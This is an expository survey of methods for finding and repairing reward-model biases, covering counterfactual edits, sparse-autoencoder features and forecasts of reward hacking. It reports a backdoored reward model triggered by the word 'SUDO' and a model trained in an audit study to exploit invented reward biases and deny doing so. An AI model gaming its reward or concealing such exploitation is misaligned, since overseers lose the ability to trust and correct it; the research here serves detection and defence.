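RATE can measure a bias only after someone has suspected it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to propose and refine possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented content. A tester working from a list of familiar biases might never have checked for the spacing bias.

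In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as giving a direct answer first. The researchers test the explanation with two edits. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. They use explanations that pass both tests as good examples in further training.

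Requiring both edits to work gives some protection against an imperfect rewriter. If the rewriter tidies every text and so raises each text's score by 0.5, a behaviour with no effect would appear to pass the first test. It would fail the second, because the score would rise when it should fall.

One prompt asked why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. In the higher-scoring response, moving the direct answer from the beginning to the end of the explanation lowered the score from 7.1 to 5.8. Some of the increase from the first edit may reflect better content rather than order, because the original response was so muddled that it suggested cattle had wings, and the new sentence made the correct answer clear.

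The researchers tested three explainers on each of three reward models, and 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests. Yet a language model given an explanation and the two responses correctly picked the higher-scoring response 82% to 92% of the time. An explanation can therefore describe a real difference between two responses without identifying what caused the difference in score. The tests were also lenient, since any change in the right direction counted, however small. As *Compared to What?* warned, harmless rewording can also shift a score, so some explanations may have passed by luck.

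To look for spurious features, He and colleagues applied their explainer to 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if the reward model had disagreed with the human choice and both edits had worked. Another language model grouped the remaining explanations into six suspected biases. The researchers illustrate these biases with a question about a model whose accuracy should be around 70% after an update. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

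| Suspected bias | Change to the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the estimate in a second sentence |
| Prestigious style | Uses more formal words, such as "anticipate" |
| Repeating the context | Begins by restating the earlier accuracy of 68% |
| Broadening the scope | Mentions other measures that the user did not ask about |
| Decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
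| Quantified uncertainty | Adds that the estimate has a confidence of 80–90% |

Someone still has to decide whether each behaviour is a fault. Stating a degree of confidence is useful when evidence supports it, but here the prompt gives no basis for 80–90%. The biases may also depend on context. In a separate analysis of 100 pairs, the researchers found that the same reward model favoured direct answers without unnecessary commentary, but sometimes favoured extra text that added little.

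### Biases in the data and biases in the model

A program can also search the comparisons themselves for cues like the boxed answer. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposes cues as short pieces of code that return true or false, such as whether a response has more than 300 words. The program runs each piece of code on every example and keeps the cues that are statistically associated with a label in each of two separate parts of the data.

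Ravuru and Srivastava applied these steps to RewardBench 2, with the following results among others. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

| Part of benchmark | Cue | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected responses | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected responses | 6.1 |
| Mathematics | The phrase "step by step" | Chosen responses | 3.8 |
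| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen responses | 2.8 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen responses | 25.5 |

In the Focus part, 82% of the responses with more than 300 words were rejected. Given the odds ratio of 6.4, this implies that about 42% of the shorter responses were rejected. A reward model could therefore do well on this part by giving long responses lower rewards, regardless of whether they stayed on the subject. In the part that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed cues passed.

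Ravuru and Srivastava describe these cues as known biases of reward models, but they did not run a reward model on this benchmark. Their results show that the data contain cues a reward model could use, but not whether any reward model uses them.

Their experiments with text classifiers show why this matters. They found ten cues in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then had a language model remove each cue without changing the correct label. The classifier BERT relied on nine of the cues, and RoBERTa relied on six. The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no detectable effect on either classifier, although they had only 27 edited examples to test it. In film reviews, words like "terrible" were strongly associated with negative labels, but removing them while keeping the opinion the same did not significantly change the classifier's predictions.

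UNMASK can find only cues that can be expressed in a line of code, so it would miss a bias towards a flattering tone. The explanations in *RewardExplainer* can describe tone, but testing them relies on a language model to make the edits.

### Using edits to repair a reward model

Developers can add edited responses to a reward model's training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a method that first asks a language model which qualities make a response good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites responses to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

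Crome also has to teach the reward model what to ignore. It does this by attaching two existing responses to an unrelated question and labelling them as a tie. Two answers about cooking are equally useless in reply to a question about history, even if one is longer and has neater headings. For each tie, training minimises

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry chance that the first response wins. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

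This avoids having to list the spurious features in advance or write two versions of equal quality, which is hard because a paraphrase may make a response better or worse.

The researchers tested Crome on their own reproduction of reWordBench because Wu and colleagues had not yet released the original. Accuracy on edited pairs rose by up to 9.1%, and Crome outperformed the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of edit. In another experiment, they used a weaker language model to make the training edits. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, a method that adds comparisons with responses to other prompts.

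| Training method | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.8 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Crome was the most accurate on both sets of pairs, but the edits still lowered its accuracy by 17 points, almost as much as they lowered RRM's. Its lead over RRM comes mainly from higher accuracy overall and only slightly from greater resistance to the edits.

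The improvement carried over to choosing responses. When each reward model picked the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties.

*DynaCF* (2026) edits texts with fixed rules that replace words and standardise layout. It keeps an edited mathematics or code example only if numbers and other key elements are unchanged. Such rules are less likely than a free rewrite to change the content by accident, but they can alter only the surface features that their designers thought of.

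Targeted repairs should also be compared with ordinary extra training. He et al. inserted the biases they suspected into rejected responses and retrained RM-Mistral-7B on the results. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the biases. On a second test, which measures bias in judging responses, the targeted data raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1%. The strongest of their three reward models improved by only about one point on either test.

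### When training will exploit a fault

Failing an edit test shows that a reward model is inconsistent, but a language model trained with it may never exploit the fault. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the effects they measure translate into the behaviour of a trained model. One reason is that the language model has to produce a feature before training can reinforce it.

The exp(r/β) rule that Luo and colleagues used for robots gives a rough idea of how much difference this makes. Suppose the penalty strength β is 1, an apology adds 2 to the score, and responses with and without apologies are otherwise equally good. Training then multiplies the odds of an apology by e², or about 7.4, so a language model that apologised in 5% of its responses before training would apologise in about 28% afterwards. The reward model could also add 2 to the score for ten quotation marks,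 but if the language model never writes them, the share of responses containing them stays at zero.

Apologies have caused this problem in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. The language model kept apologising, which earned inflated scores, until training collapsed. The safety part of RewardBench 2 would be a poor test for this fault, because apologies there usually appear in the better response.

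A tester can therefore get more relevant results by editing responses from the language model that will be trained and checking how often each suspected feature already appears in them. A rare feature still matters if it changes the score a lot, because long training with a weak penalty can make it common.

Repairing one bias can also make another more important. In an example from *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a length penalty during training shortened responses, as intended, but the language model then exploited other features that the reward model favoured. A check on a fixed set of responses can miss this, because the new behaviour appears only after training. The paper proves that developers can detect the shift by testing the trained model's own responses and measuring other features as well as the one they tried to fix.

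## Looking inside the reward model for the features it uses

Researchers can also look inside a reward model and list the features that raise or lower its scores, which may reveal a feature that nobody thought to test by editing texts. Saliency maps served a similar purpose in the gridworld and the Atari games, where they highlighted parts of an image. In language, qualities such as tone are not confined to any one word, so researchers study the model's internal state.

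### Reading a score as a sum

Most reward models that give a single score are language models with a different last step. A language model processes a text in layers and ends with a list of numbers, its final internal state. An ordinary model converts this state into a probability for every possible next word. A reward model converts the state at the end of the response into one number:

r = w · h + b.

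Here h is the state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding the results. In a typical model with 8 billion parameters, h and w each have 4,096 numbers.

Suppose the state has only two numbers, the weights are (0.5, 1.5) and b is 0. Each correct step in a response adds (1, 0) to the state, and an apology adds (0.6, 0.8). A correct step then raises the reward by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and an apology raises it by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.5.

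| Response | Correct steps | Apologies | Internal state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | (4, 0) | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 |

Each feature adds its strength multiplied by its worth to the total reward. B scores higher because of its apology, although it has half as many correct steps as A.

### How a sparse autoencoder supplies the features

In the example, both features change the first number in the state, so nobody could separate them by looking at that number alone. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to separate them. Its encoder gives each feature i a strength zᵢ and sets all but a few strengths to zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ, such as (0.6, 0.8) for the apology, and adds the results to rebuild the state. Training makes the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original,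 and needs no labels. The score is then approximately

r ≈ Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + constant.

One unit of feature i changes the reward by w · dᵢ. A researcher can calculate this product for every feature and examine those with the largest values first, without already suspecting a particular feature.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model, a design they call SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the autoencoder had 65,536 features, of which 192 could be active at once. They then removed the later layers, froze the encoder, gave each feature one weight, and trained these weights and the earlier layers on ordinary preference comparisons. SARM's score is exactly the sum of each feature's strength times its weight.

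This design did not make the reward model less accurate. The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while an ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion scored 71.8. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4.

They also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for safe responses to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. Changing the weight changes the score of any response that activates the feature, so the useful finding is that the feature was active mainly on those safe responses, as it should have been.

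### When a feature has the wrong name

Because an autoencoder does not label the features it finds, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o texts that activated each feature and asked it to describe the feature.

| GPT-4o's description | Weight in the score | One text that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A calculation with its final answer in a box |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | A closing offer to answer more questions |
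| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

Some of these features may respond to spurious cues that their descriptions don't mention. Two of the three sample texts for "calculations and programming" have a boxed answer, the same cue that reWordBench exposed by swapping formats. The closing offer has no obvious connection to ethics, so the second feature may partly reward a stock phrase.

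Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons. They gave each of 16,384 features a score,

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ is the feature's total strength in preferred responses, h⁻ is its total in rejected ones, and C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the leading features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest rating.

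The top feature, number 1472, had a score of 0.59. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. But a positive score means the feature is more active in the preferred responses, which are usually the safer ones, so it may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Shi and colleagues also asked people to rate 500 random features. More than 80% of the ratings matched exactly, and none differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. This agreement shows that the ratings are consistent, but the people and GPT-4o read the same sample texts, so both could make the same mistake if the samples are misleading. Plausible explanations can also be wrong about causes. He and colleagues found that fewer than half of their explanations passed two counterfactual edits.

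Testing a feature on new texts can settle what it responds to. For the "calculations" feature, a tester would remove the box and keep the mathematics, then put a box around a sentence with no mathematics. If the feature's strength depends on the box rather than the mathematics, the description is wrong.

### Features that accompany a fault without causing it

Even a correctly named feature may have little effect on the score. Nadaf (2026) tested for this kind of gap with *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP part, which processes the result. The final state is the sum of what all these parts add to it, so the score can be split exactly into a contribution from each part. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effect of patching, which replaces one part's activity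 with its activity on another response.

The two measures, contribution and patching effect, disagreed. For one pair of responses in a Skywork reward model, the last layer's MLP made the largest contribution, 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31. Across 64 parts, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 in this model and −0.027 in a second, ArmoRM. These averages rest on only one pair of responses for each of three qualities. The disagreement still has a sound general explanation. All later layers depend on the first, while other parts can make up for a change in a late layer.

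Nadaf also estimated directions for six concepts and compared them with the Skywork model's weights. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both directions raised the score, by 0.77 and 0.71 per unit. The two directions may share a more general feature, such as a fluent style, that the model rewards. A tester could remove the shared part of the directions and measure each effect again.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows how large the difference between detecting and correcting a fault can be. The study changed responses in ways that should not alter their ranking but did:

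- GPT-4o replaced influential words with synonyms until the ranking flipped.
- A program attached a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one.
- A program inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt, which reversed rankings in a reward model that other researchers had deliberately poisoned.

The researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish changed pairs from the originals, using either raw internal states or autoencoder features. They then tried two repairs. One suppressed the features that the changes had made unusually active, and the other used all the features to learn a correction to the score. These results are for conversations about harmlessness.

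| Reward model and change | Detected from raw states | Detected from features | Rankings restored by suppression | Rankings restored by correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama, synonyms | 50.9% | 94.6% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Skywork Llama, warning and praise | 68.9% | 93.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Skywork Qwen, synonyms | 56.1% | 94.9% | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| Skywork Qwen, warning and praise | 77.5% | 94.9% | 60.5% | 95.2% |
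| Poisoned model, "SUDO" | 54.3% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 21.3% |

Suppressing the selected features worked well for the planted word, which suggests that they carried its effect. For synonyms, suppression restored fewer than half of the flipped rankings, although the classifier detected about 95% of cases. The classifier may partly have been detecting GPT-4o's style. A useful control would be to test it on synonym changes that leave the ranking intact. If it flags those too, it is detecting the rewriting rather than the fault.

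Suppression also made other judgements less accurate. The suppression for synonyms lowered the Skywork Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%, while the learned correction left it at 83.0%.

Shi and colleagues tested their safety features by changing the training data. They used the 32 features to find the preference pairs from which a model seemed to learn the most about safety, reversed the labels on some of those pairs, and trained new reward models. As baselines, they reversed the labels on random pairs and on pairs with the largest gap in reward. The table gives benchmark accuracy for the smaller of their two models, which started at 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat.

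| How they chose the pairs | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Largest reward gap | 89.9% | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Safety features | 83.1% | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Reversing about 500 comparisons lowered safety accuracy by nine points, while reversing even 5% of comparisons did not harm chat performance. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy to 94.2%. The features clearly identify influential training data, but this does not prove that they determine the score, because they could simply be good at recognising comparisons about safety. A tester could check this by suppressing the features in the finished reward model and, as a control, suppressing the same number of random features.

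### Features that the autoencoder misses

An autoencoder can also fail to learn a feature that matters. Suppose the one in the two-number example learned only the direction for correct steps. The closest it could get to response B's state of (2.6, 0.8) would be (2.6, 0). Part of the apology would be counted as correct steps, giving 2.6 of them instead of two. The rest of the apology would be left out, so the reconstruction would explain only 1.3 of the score of 2.5.

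A tester can look for such gaps by comparing the sum of the contributions with the actual score. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reduced the gap by training their autoencoder to preserve the score as well as the state. SARM has no gap, but many of its features are active too rarely for GPT-4o to describe.

The choice of training text also matters. Shi and colleagues trained their autoencoder on general text and then on safety data. Without the second stage, reversing 0.5% of the labels reduced safety accuracy only to 91.1%, compared with 83.1% for the full method. The general autoencoder was much worse at finding the comparisons that mattered for safety accuracy.

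A stricter test is a blind audit, in which one team plants a fault and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues built a language model for this purpose in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an open replication based on Llama-3.3-70B, which was trained to exploit a series of invented reward-model biases and to deny doing so. It never admitted to reward hacking when auditors questioned it directly. Outside reviewers cannot recognise the biases from the model's answers alone because they are fictional.

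That audit examines a policy, though, and auditors cannot question a reward model about itself. The experiment on the poisoned reward model is closer to what a tester would need, but the researchers knew the trigger and used examples of it to choose which features to suppress. In a blind version, the auditors would get only the reward model and ordinary text. If they missed the planted feature, either the autoencoder or their way of using it would have failed.

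### Edits that change the score but not the policy

Once researchers have found a suspicious direction, they can remove it from the reward model's weights. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this in *HARVE*. They collected pairs in which a reward model preferred a flawed response to a good one, and averaged the difference between the two internal states. If v is this direction, scaled to length 1, the new weights are

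w − α(w · v)v,

where α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, the direction has no effect on the score. With α above 1, the reward model penalises what it used to reward. The researchers chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, and they removed several directions at once.

This edit is risky when features overlap. In the two-number example, removing the apology direction with α = 1 gives new weights of (−0.4, 0.3). An apology now adds nothing to the score, but each correct step lowers it by 0.4 because the two directions partly overlap. Response A scores −1.6 and B scores −0.8, so B still wins. Setting the apology's own weight to zero, as SARM allows, would leave each correct step worth 0.5, and A would win 2.0 to 1.0.

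Across eight reward models, Liu and colleagues' edit raised accuracy on the targeted faults by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two retraining methods. On a separate benchmark, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points, but some scores fell, including one model's accuracy in mathematics, which dropped from 36.2% to 28.9%. These figures measure how the reward models rank fixed responses. Nadaf lists as an open question whether such edits carry over to a policy trained on the edited reward.

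Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) trained policies for *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with one of five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fixed each of these neurons at its median value, so that it could no longer respond to the text. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX, another reward model.

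The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and trained the language model Gemma 2 on these choices. The last two rows below compare Gemma 2's answers before and after this training.

| | GRM, original | GRM, neurons fixed | FsfairX, original | FsfairX, neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices favouring the longer answer | 54.9% | 51.7% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
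| Share favouring more exclamation marks | 67.6% | 61.9% | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Change in answer length after training | +16% | +14% | +22% | +22% |
| Change in bold text after training | +43% | +36% | +26% | +24% |

The edit slightly reduced the biases in the choices and in the trained model for GRM, but made almost no difference to either for FsfairX. Yet Gemma's win rate rose from 55.3% to 57.8% with the edited FsfairX when another language model judged its answers with a correction for length. The measured biases had hardly changed, so removing them probably does not explain the improvement.

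A neuron whose activity follows length may have little influence on the score, or other neurons may carry the same information. Holding the same number of random neurons fixed would show whether the choice of neurons matters. To test whether an edit affects the policy, researchers must train at least two policies from the same starting point, one on the original reward model and one on the edited one.

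Beigi and colleagues provide stronger evidence that changing features can change a policy. They start with a language model already trained with RLHF and reconstruct a reward that would explain how its behaviour changed. Their method uses the exp(r/β) rule in reverse. If β = 1 and training made one kind of response three times as common relative to another, its reward must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. In practice, they train a network to pick out the trained model's answer when it is mixed with four answers from the original model.

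In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. An autoencoder then split the reconstructed reward into features. The researchers flagged a feature if it raised the score on known examples of reward hacking and its average contribution there was more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they flagged 22 features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

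They then trained the language models further, with a penalty on the flagged features. In one experiment, the gap between the learned score and the reference score fell from 1.86 to 0.41. In another, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking, so people must already know what the fault looks like. It also needs a trained policy, and it can reveal only what that policy learned to exploit. The flagged features come from a reconstructed reward, which may differ from the original because several different rewards could explain the same behaviour. A tester who has the original reward model should edit texts to check whether it responds to the same features.

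### Predicting which quality a policy will sacrifice

Nadaf asks whether a measurement taken before reinforcement learning could predict which of a policy's qualities will get worse during training. The library includes a "distortion index", which estimates how well a set of tests covers each quality. Nadaf has proposed, but not yet run, an experiment to check the index: leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, calculate the index, train a policy, and see whether that quality gets worse.

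The closest later work predicts a policy's response from scores alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample answers from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. Their forecast for a feature is

change in feature ≈ κ × Cov(feature, change in score),

where κ depends on the training, and the covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature also gain more from the edit. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, two with 100 words and no headers and two with 300 words and headers. If the edit adds 1 to the score of any answer with headers, the covariance with length is 150 − 200 × 0.5 = 50. Answers should get longer, although nobody increased the reward for length.

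To test the forecast, Wang and colleagues retrained a small reward model to give more or less credit for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A control version had the same training examples without these changes. They fixed their forecasts before starting the 54 training runs. In two of the eight altered versions, answers grew uncontrollably long, so the main analysis covers the other six. The forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its predictions were consistent, and it explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length.

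A second forecast combined the reward for each feature, measured by deleting the feature from a text, with how the features co-occur. It explained only 50% of the overall change and 7% of the change in length. In the retrained reward models, longer answers with more formatting also gained reward in ways that the deletions did not capture. The reward estimated for each autoencoder feature could mislead in the same way if the list of features is incomplete.

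The researchers could also predict lost quality without naming the features responsible. They measured the gap between the learned score and the average score from two stronger reward models. Over training steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six planted edits by their effect on this gap closely matched the measured one (correlation 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the order had reversed (correlation −0.77), so a short trial run would have ranked some edits wrongly. When the researchers instead replaced the reward model with three better ones, the forecast order held to the end.

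Two other studies also make predictions without looking inside the reward model. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) shows that if a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, researchers can approximate the best policy for it by combining policies already trained on the old rewards. *SimHack* (2026) predicts when reward hacking will become common. It finds that the same starting policy can begin hacking at very different times under different training recipes, and that a policy that hacks more at the start may take longer to hack regularly. Inspecting the reward model alone is therefore unlikely to predict the timing.

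None of these methods answers Nadaf's question about the reward model's internals, but researchers could test it with planted changes like those Wang and colleagues used. One team could secretly change how much reward the model gives for some feature. A second team would use only the model's internal activity to name the feature and predict how a policy will respond. Training the policy would then show whether the second team was right.
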